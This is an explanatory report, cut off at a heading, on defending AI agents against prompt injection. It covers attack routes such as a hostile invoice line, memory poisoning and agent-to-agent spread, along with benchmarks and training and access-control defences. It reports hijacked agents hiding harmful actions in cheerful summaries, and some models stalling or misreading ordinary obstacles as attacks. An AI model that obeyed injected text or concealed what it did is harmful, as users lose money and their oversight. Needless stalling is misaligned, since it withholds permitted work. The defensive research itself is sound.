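# Protecting AI agents from manipulation: model training, access limits, behaviour monitoring and automated response

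## How AI agents are manipulated and how protection is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, that let it act with little supervision. People use agents to answer messages, book travel, write software and pay bills. Almost all of these jobs require the agent to read material written by strangers, some of whom try to manipulate it. A *prompt injection* is text meant to steer a language model away from what its user or developer wants. An *indirect prompt injection* is one placed in content, such as an email or a web page, that an agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. A *hijacked agent* is one that has started to carry out the attacker's goal. Engineers have proposed dozens of defences, but comparing them takes some care because different teams can use "attack success rate" to mean quite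 different things.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle of reading, deciding and acting. The model first receives the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer describes the model's job. It may look up background documents and reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a *tool call*, a request to run a named tool with given inputs, such as a payment tool with an account number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result along with everything before it and makes further tool calls until it has a final answer for the user.

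*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate channels, whereas an agent keeps them all in a single context. This makes the agent vulnerable to manipulation. Developers mark where the user's request ends and a tool's result begins, but the model reads the markers as part of the same sequence, and nothing forces it to give the developer's instruction more weight than a well-phrased one from an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as the latest form of an old problem in computer security: if a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, outsiders can send it commands disguised as data.

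### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose a company runs an accounts assistant, an agent with access to the company's mailbox, supplier records and bank account. A bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the month's invoices. One invoice contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details.

The assistant calls a tool to open the invoices, which adds their text, including the instruction, to its context. If the model treats that line as information about the invoice, it pays the account already on file. If it treats the line as a command, it overwrites the supplier's record with its next tool call and sends the money to the attacker with the one after. Next month's payment will also go to the attacker, because the record stays changed. The bookkeeper may not notice, because users tend to see only an agent's closing message, which can be a cheerful and incomplete summary, as Dziemian,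 Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injection attacks from ordinary false data by what the owner of a piece of text has the authority to decide. A biller sets the amount of a bill, so an inflated amount on an invoice is ordinary false data, which could fool a human clerk as well. A biller has no authority over the company's own records, so an instruction to rewrite them is an attack. The sender of an unrelated email in the same mailbox has no part in the task, so any attempt by that sender to redirect the assistant is also an attack. Ignoring everything outsiders write would not solve the problem, because the assistant has to read the invoice to find out what to pay.

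### Where hostile text enters

A user who tries to talk a customer-service agent into revealing internal data is attempting *direct* prompt injection. In *indirect* injection, the hostile text arrives in content the agent retrieves, such as emails, web pages, shared documents, code comments or images. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct injection. Indirect injection also works on commercial products, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot showed in 2025.

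Attackers can also use three entry points that are easier to overlook: tool descriptions, stored notes and other agents. Agent software usually places a description of every available tool in the model's context, so whoever supplies a tool can write text that the model will read. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an attacker who gets a false note stored ("this supplier has moved banks") can affect payments weeks after the invoice has left the context. In *Agentic AI Security*, Datta, Nahin and colleagues (2025) list this *memory poisoning* among the main threats particular to agents. They also describe injections that spread from one agent to another. For example, if one agent reads the mail and passes summaries to a second that makes payments, an injected instruction can reach the second agent through a channel it trusts. In one set of tests they cite, 94.4% of agents were vulnerable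 to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to the abuse of trust between agents. These figures cover 2025 systems and count every agent that at least one attack could beat, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

### Attack success, utility and false alarms

The *attack success rate* is measured per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. Anthropic's safety report for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the company's Claude Sonnet 5, with written reasoning switched on and no extra filter for injections, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios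 (17.5%).

The right measure of attack success depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic made the same point when it released a browser agent with an attack success rate of about 1%, which it said "still represents meaningful risk".

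However, real attempts are not independent. When CAISI tried each of five attacker goals against an agent 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every goal had been equally easy to reach, 25 tries would have achieved almost all of them. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, which can't be seen from an average. The average also doesn't reflect how much each goal matters, since sending a harmless email to a stranger counted as much as running a malicious program.

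Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. A test that requires only the harmful action will count more successes from the same behaviour.

A low attack success rate means little if the agent no longer completes its legitimate tasks. *Utility* is the share of those tasks that an agent still completes with a defence on, and researchers measure it both with and without attacks. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at first had an attack success rate of zero, but run records showed that it had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The experimenters had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before the attack success rate was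 a useful measure of its security.

Two more numbers measure how well a detector spots attacks. The *detection rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events it flags. If 10 invoices in 10,000 carry hostile instructions, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will raise about 109 alarms, of which nine are for real attacks.

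### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of recorded attacks. It takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it, and it can test two defences on the same attacks. However, a defence can do well by picking up on the wording of those particular attacks. An *adaptive attacker* uses what it knows about the defence to revise the attack until it works. Tests differ in how much this attacker knows. In *MetaPI*, the attacker may know the model and the design of the defence, while in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) the attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeded.

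How well protected an agent appears can depend on which attacks are used to test it. CAISI staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks fairly well. On tasks not used to develop the new attacks, the best of them succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

Adaptive tests, by contrast, can overstate how vulnerable an agent is. Anthropic calls its own "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts at each, while a real attacker usually can't see the target's set-up and risks discovery with every try. Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat because scores depend on the attacker's skill as well as the defence, so a low score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attacker.

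### AgentDojo

Most papers on defences report results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). Its four environments are an office suite (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with dummy data and working tools. In one of the banking tasks, which is close to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the same environment is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

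The test cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and place the attack text where the agent will read it while doing the user task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which made 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which researchers were using in 2026, has 949 pairs, according to the breakdown in *SecOPD* (2026); the whole increase is in the office environment.

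After each run, ordinary code compares the state of the mailbox or bank account with its state before. One check tests whether the agent did the user's task, and another tests whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Because the two checks are separate, they can record success for both the user and the attacker in a single run, for example when the assistant pays every invoice but also changes the bank details.

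The early results showed why security and utility should be reported together. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a possible injection raised so many false alarms that utility fell significantly. Repeating the user's request after each tool call worked reasonably well, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubted it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

AgentDojo's developers built it so that others could add attacks fitted to each new defence, rather than as a static benchmark. Ma and colleagues observe that most teams instead run the hand-written attacks that came with it and report a single average. Such tests are now largely too easy for strong models. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that its models had saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection.

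Wang, Li and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks favour tasks whose instructions spell everything out, which makes defences that block the influence of what the agent reads look better than they are. Under a less explicit request, such as "Pay this month's invoices", the agent has to get the payees and amounts from the documents. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's basic design and adds open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it works. *MetaPI* reports that AgentDojo was still the most popular benchmark of its kind in November 2026. For many defences, AgentDojo figures are the main ones available.

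### Five views on protection

Some of the proposed protections come from corporate security and predate agents. *Behaviour analytics* (UEBA) is software that learns what is normal for each user, device or agent and flags departures from it. A *trust score* is a continually updated number, computed from behaviour, that is used to set how much access a user or agent gets. *Automated response* is software that contains a suspected attack without waiting for a person, for instance by suspending an account.

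Large companies tend to combine several kinds of protection, so the five views below differ mainly over which one should carry the weight.

AI laboratories control how their models are trained, so they have put much of their effort into training them to resist manipulation. Anthropic plants prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing them. Laboratories differ in their confidence, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

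Many academic security researchers assume that some attacks will get through, and want to limit what a deceived agent can do. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed one such system, FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent.

The third view, monitoring users and agents for abnormal behaviour, appeals to people who already defend company networks that way. They often also support the fourth, automatic blocking and response. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, argued for both at a conference in June 2026. In Poireault's report on the talk, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Fogel says that monitoring has to run at the same speed as the agents because attacks can unfold within minutes.

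The fifth view is that people should stay in charge of consequential actions. Meta's "rule of two" is a compact version of this view. Under the rule, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The accounts assistant has all three, so it would need a person's approval to work through the invoices.

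## The case for training models to ignore hostile instructions

Training aims to make the accounts assistant's model always treat the line in the invoice as information. If it did, the company could let the assistant pay bills without a person checking each one. Every product built on a trained model also gets the model's resistance, including products whose developers add no protection of their own. Training may also suit the problem better than a fixed filter, because telling the amount on an invoice apart from an instruction to change the bank details takes some understanding of what an invoice is for.

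Training a model to ignore hostile instructions makes it less likely to follow them but does not rule it out. How much protection this gives depends on how often the model still follows such instructions and how easily an attacker can find ones that work.

### Ranks, markers and preferences

In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt ranked highest, followed by the user's request, then text from web pages and tools. If a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for a shorter answer, the example answer in the training data followed both. If they conflicted, the example answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. For the accounts assistant, a training example would pair the invoice containing the injected line with the tool call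 the model would make for the same invoice without that line.

A model can apply such a ranking only if it can tell where each piece of text comes from, and attackers can imitate the markers that separate one source from another. StruQ, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the same year, used ordinary software to put the user's instruction and the outside data into separate fields between reserved markers. The software also deleted any copies of those markers from the data before the model saw it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the data field sometimes contained an extra instruction, but the example answer responded only to the instruction field. This taught the model to decide whether to follow an instruction by its position rather than its wording.

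StruQ's training data contained only good answers. SecAlign, which researchers at Berkeley and Meta introduced later in 2024, added bad ones. Each example has an input *x* with an injected instruction, a preferred answer *y*⁺ that does what the user asked, and a rejected answer *y*⁻ that obeys the injection. Nobody has to label these pairs, because software makes them by splicing an instruction from one training example into the data of another. Training then minimises this quantity:

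−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training began, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The quantity falls when the model makes the good answer more likely or the bad answer less likely. StruQ's examples only trained the model to make the good answer more likely.

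In most of the experiments behind these methods, a model answered one request about one piece of text. An agent may make dozens of tool calls, and it should follow some of the instructions it finds, such as a supplier's note to quote the invoice number with the payment. Researchers later broke both StruQ and SecAlign with attacks tailored to them.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of injections can learn to recognise just that set. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for what it does, allows the attacks to change during training. In a typical set-up, an attacking model writes an injection and places it in a simulated email or web page. The agent then works on an ordinary task that involves reading that email or page, and software checks whether it followed the injection and whether it finished the task. The attacker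 gets a reward if the agent carried out the injected goal, and the agent gets one if it finished the user's task without doing so. Training on these rewards improves both models slightly, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker the company trained through this kind of *self-play*, in which opponents improve by competing. OpenAI wanted its search for weaknesses to keep pace with its models, because its existing methods did not scale and its latest models already scored near the maximum on the common tests.

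The agent's reward has to depend partly on finishing the task, because otherwise the agent could earn it by refusing to work. The agent also trains only against attacks that the attacking model can find. Human attackers may find others, which is a good reason to have people test trained models too.

### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI models, with several AI laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes as partners. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved an agent using tools such as email or shopping systems, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved an agent operating a computer through the screen. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action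 they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The per-attempt rates include rough drafts, because participants could test an attack and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and about 13% of those submissions succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts.

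Most attacks had to stay hidden from the user to count as successful, so after code had checked for the harmful action, a language model scored the agent's final message. Many harmful actions were left out of the count as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the requirements in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the message met the requirements in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action. This implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate of successful attacks.

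Which of the two rates matters more depends on whether the damage can be reversed. A bookkeeper who reads "I also updated the supplier's bank details" can change them back before the next payment, but a payment that has already gone out may be lost whether or not the agent reports it. Training a model to resist hijacking does not reliably make it disclose the hijackings that still succeed. Among the three Claude models, the more resistant ones also concealed less, but Dziemian and colleagues found no consistent pattern across companies.

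They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Training seems to have taught the strongest models to resist simple attacks but left weaknesses that models from different companies share, perhaps because they all learn to follow instructions in similar ways. Meta's SecAlign-70B, a later and much larger model trained in a similar way to SecAlign, was one of the open-weight models, which generally resisted attacks less well than Claude and GPT.

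Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers rarely see so much of the conversation. They still conclude that developers should limit what agents can do as well as train them.

### Results without added safeguards

Companies usually run filters around their models, so a product's attack success rate depends on the filters as well as the model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results with those filters off.

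The coding attacks came from Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. For computer use, Shade practised directly on the 14 test scenarios. It made 200 attempts per scenario in both tests. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments not used in training. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, based on a fixed benchmark of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan gathered in a later competition. The other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used written reasoning.

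| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 5.5% |

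The attack success rate fell about thirteenfold in coding and computer use from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and more than eightfold in browsing. These are large gains for one upgrade, and filters did not contribute to them. They can't all be credited to training against injections, though, because the new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for Luna, the least resistant model in the same family. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan built the benchmark with several developers, and it tested the other companies' models through their public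 services, which may have had extra safeguards running that would have improved their results. Attacks collected in a competition also tend to work best on the models that took part in it, and Anthropic warned that the result for one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not comparable for this reason.

### What repeated attempts achieve

At a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, 200 independent attempts have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰) of producing at least one success. If all 40 coding scenarios were equally hard, we would expect Shade to succeed in about 27 of them, but it succeeded in only 13. The rate corresponds to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, or three or four on average in each of those 13 scenarios.

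The computer-use test shows even stronger clustering. Opus 5's rate of 0.54% corresponds to 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. All 15 occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. If the successes had been distributed at random, they would have breached about nine scenarios.

Uneven difficulty always lowers the number of breached scenarios below what the average rate suggests. The function 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* climbs quickly while *p* is small and then flattens. Once an attacker is almost sure to breach a scenario, weakening its defences further adds almost nothing to the count, whereas the same weakening in a well-defended scenario could add a breach.

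Older Claude models followed this pattern too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent and the targets equally hard, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, compared with nearly 100% under the same assumptions.

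An attacker therefore gains less from persistence than the formula implies, but still gains a lot. In the public competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, the average success rate is a poor guide to the risk a company's own agent faces. The accounts assistant may resemble the 13 computer-use scenarios in which no attack succeeded, or the one in which about 1 in 13 attempts did. Even 200 failed attacks in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. An attacker who can choose among many companies and tasks only needs to find the vulnerable ones.

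### Figures for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the company's best result on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Gray Swan had by then expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5 scored 4.8% within 15 attempts on this version, compared with 2.0% on the earlier version in July, so results from the two versions should not be compared directly. The strongest model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the rest scored between 24% and 53%.

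Fable 5.1 looks much worse in coding, where Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios. This is mostly because a classifier meant to catch cybersecurity misuse passed 95% of the answered requests to the older Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Its true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 0.8%, and the requests the classifier left with Fable 5.1 may have contained easier attacks.

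The same rerouting affected a new run of Opus 5, in which Opus 4.8 handled 57% of answered requests. Shade's success rate rose to 2.68%, with breaches in 27 scenarios. (This matches the 27 calculated earlier only by coincidence, because at a 2.68% success rate, nearly all scenarios would have been breached if they were equally hard.) Because of the rerouting, July's 0.56% is the better measure of how well Opus 5 itself resisted that version of Shade.

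Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in every scenario. It succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, but every success against Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic treats this version as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. But Opus 5 lost most of the resistance it had shown in July when the attacker improved, which suggests that it had not learned a general rule about whose instructions to follow. Fable 5.1's own record is more encouraging, though it covers only a filtered share of the requests.

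Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was similar to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The model also refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. Resisting prompt injection and refusing harmful requests from users are separate skills, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

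OpenAI's GPT-6 models appear to have narrowed the gap. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT consultancy ctsd, gives failure rates against indirect injections of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and 4.8% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches its result within 15 attempts on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, so both figures probably come from there. If so, Astra failed slightly less often than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July on the smaller version.

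OpenAI reported that Sol and Luna, the two GPT-6 models it brought to ChatGPT in October, resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect injections respectively, according to Bao Yilong's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. They scored 99.99% and 99.79% on a test of ranking instructions by source, the idea from 2024. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to strengthen the models and to test them, so the scores mainly reflect attacks of the kind GPT-Red finds. The company also noted a side effect: the models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in a test for prompt injections.

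### Do abler models resist better?

Results from the public competition suggest that laboratories can't rely on the problem shrinking as their models improve. Across all 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance did rise with ability among the Claude 4.5 models, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against the mid-sized Sonnet and 1.3% against the small Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

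Anthropic's more capable models can be easier to hijack than its less capable ones. Anthropic describes its Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, and when it released Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But in the July browsing test, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts and Sonnet 5 in 0.93%. The gap also appeared in a revised browsing test with 110 environments, which Anthropic ran in September. The rate was 6.04% for Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, and 0.28% for Sonnet 5.

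Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Mythos 5 in browsing, but it did worse when operating a computer and on the Gray Swan benchmark. The two were close in coding. One possible explanation for the browsing result is that the testers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7, and such attacks may carry over better to models trained in a similar way. A model that did well in one setting did not always do well in another.

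Written reasoning, which usually makes models more capable, has no consistent effect either. In the September computer-use test, turning it off raised attackers' success rate against Opus 5 from 0.18% to 3.57%. July's computer-use figures had shown almost no difference, but Gray Swan later found that reasoning had stayed on in the runs where it was meant to be off. In the July browsing test, by contrast, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning on and 17.8% with it off. A company choosing a model for its accounts assistant would do better to test candidates on its own mailbox and payment tools, using the reasoning setting it plans to deploy, than to pick the model with the highest general scores.

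## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even the best-trained models sometimes follow an injected instruction, so supporters of the second view rely on ordinary software outside the model to decide whether each action may go ahead. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The accounts assistant doesn't need to recognise the hostile instruction in the invoice if it lacks the authority to carry it out.

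Advocates of limiting what a deceived agent can do take their main precedent from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could never run that text as a command. They did not rely on getting better at spotting hostile input. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the same fix does not work inside a language model, but it can work on the model's tool calls, which have a name and a list of inputs that software can check.

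A check in code also gives a different kind of assurance from training. If a rule forbids an action and the software applies the rule correctly, the action is blocked however the attack is worded.

### Three older principles

The first principle is *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its current task needs. The accounts assistant needs to read invoices and make payments this month, but it does not need to edit supplier records.

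Security engineers have also used *reference monitors* since the 1970s. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that every action must pass. It has to resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the natural place for it is between the model and its tools.

The third principle, from the Biba integrity model, is that low-trust data should not influence high-trust actions. A program that reads low-trust data drops to that level of trust and can no longer authorise anything important. Applied strictly, this would stop the attack on the accounts assistant, but it would also stop the assistant from doing its job, because reading an invoice would remove its authority to pay it. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this problem by separating the part of the agent that reads from the part that decides.

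### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a CaMeL version of the accounts assistant to pay the month's invoices. The first model, the planner, sees the request and the tool descriptions but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program with these steps:

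1. Find the invoices that arrived this month.
2. Extract the supplier's name and the amount from each one.
3. Look up the supplier's account in the company's records.
4. Pay the amount to that account.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second step it gives each invoice to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The hostile line may well fool this model, but the model can only return a name and an amount, which the program stores. The planner never sees these values. The program has no step that edits a supplier's record, and nothing in an invoice can add one. An invoice can only affect which of the program's existing branches runs, for example if the planner told the program to skip invoices for zero.

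A fixed plan is not enough, because the planner might have written a program that takes the account number from the invoice and so pays whatever account the attacker put there. The interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this against the company's policy before it runs a tool. A sensible policy would accept an account number only from the bookkeeper or the supplier records, so the interpreter would stop the payment. But the policy would have to accept an amount from the invoice, because the assistant has nowhere else to get it.

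According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it. CaMeL's developers also showed that it can leak information indirectly. If confidential data determines which steps a program takes, an outsider who can observe the steps may learn something about the data.

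### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), does not need a complete plan before the first tool call. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

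Software checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it.

With a simple agent, these rules block too many actions, because once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a named variable before the model sees it. The model can then pass "the amount from invoice 3" to the payment tool without reading the invoice. If its next step depends on the invoice's contents, it can have an isolated model read the invoice and answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. A company may let such an answer influence a payment, because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to change bank details.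 An attacker could still make the isolated model give the wrong answer.

In AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policy checks were off and none when they were on. The test had unusually complete labels, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used. A company has to work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

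These protections greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, and FIDES with its checks on completed 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise FIDES's 8-point lead over a simple agent under policy checks, but that agent completed only 42%. Banking had the largest absolute drop, from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Some other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

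### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and adds software that checks each tool call before it runs. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the inputs meet certain conditions. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. For the month's invoices, the policy might let the assistant read the mailbox and pay accounts already on file. If the hostile line fooled the model into trying to edit a supplier's record, the assistant would get an error message and could carry on with the invoices.

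Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has looked up a supplier, the policy can be narrowed to that supplier's account. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause these updates to loosen the policy.

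Shi and colleagues deal with this by having a logic solver, which does not read the hostile text as instructions, compare the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update can remove permissions without approval, but adding one requires approval from a person or a predefined rule. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests added permissions.

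Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues report that it preserved utility. They automatically approved every request for more permissions to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement did not contribute to this result. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed and zero when a person reviewed the policies. On ASB, a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. These results are for fixed attacks, although Progent also remained effective in Narisetty and colleagues' small retest with an adaptive attacker.

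Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well. It cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B. A company can therefore combine a well-trained model with restrictions on its tools.

### Design patterns and the rule of two

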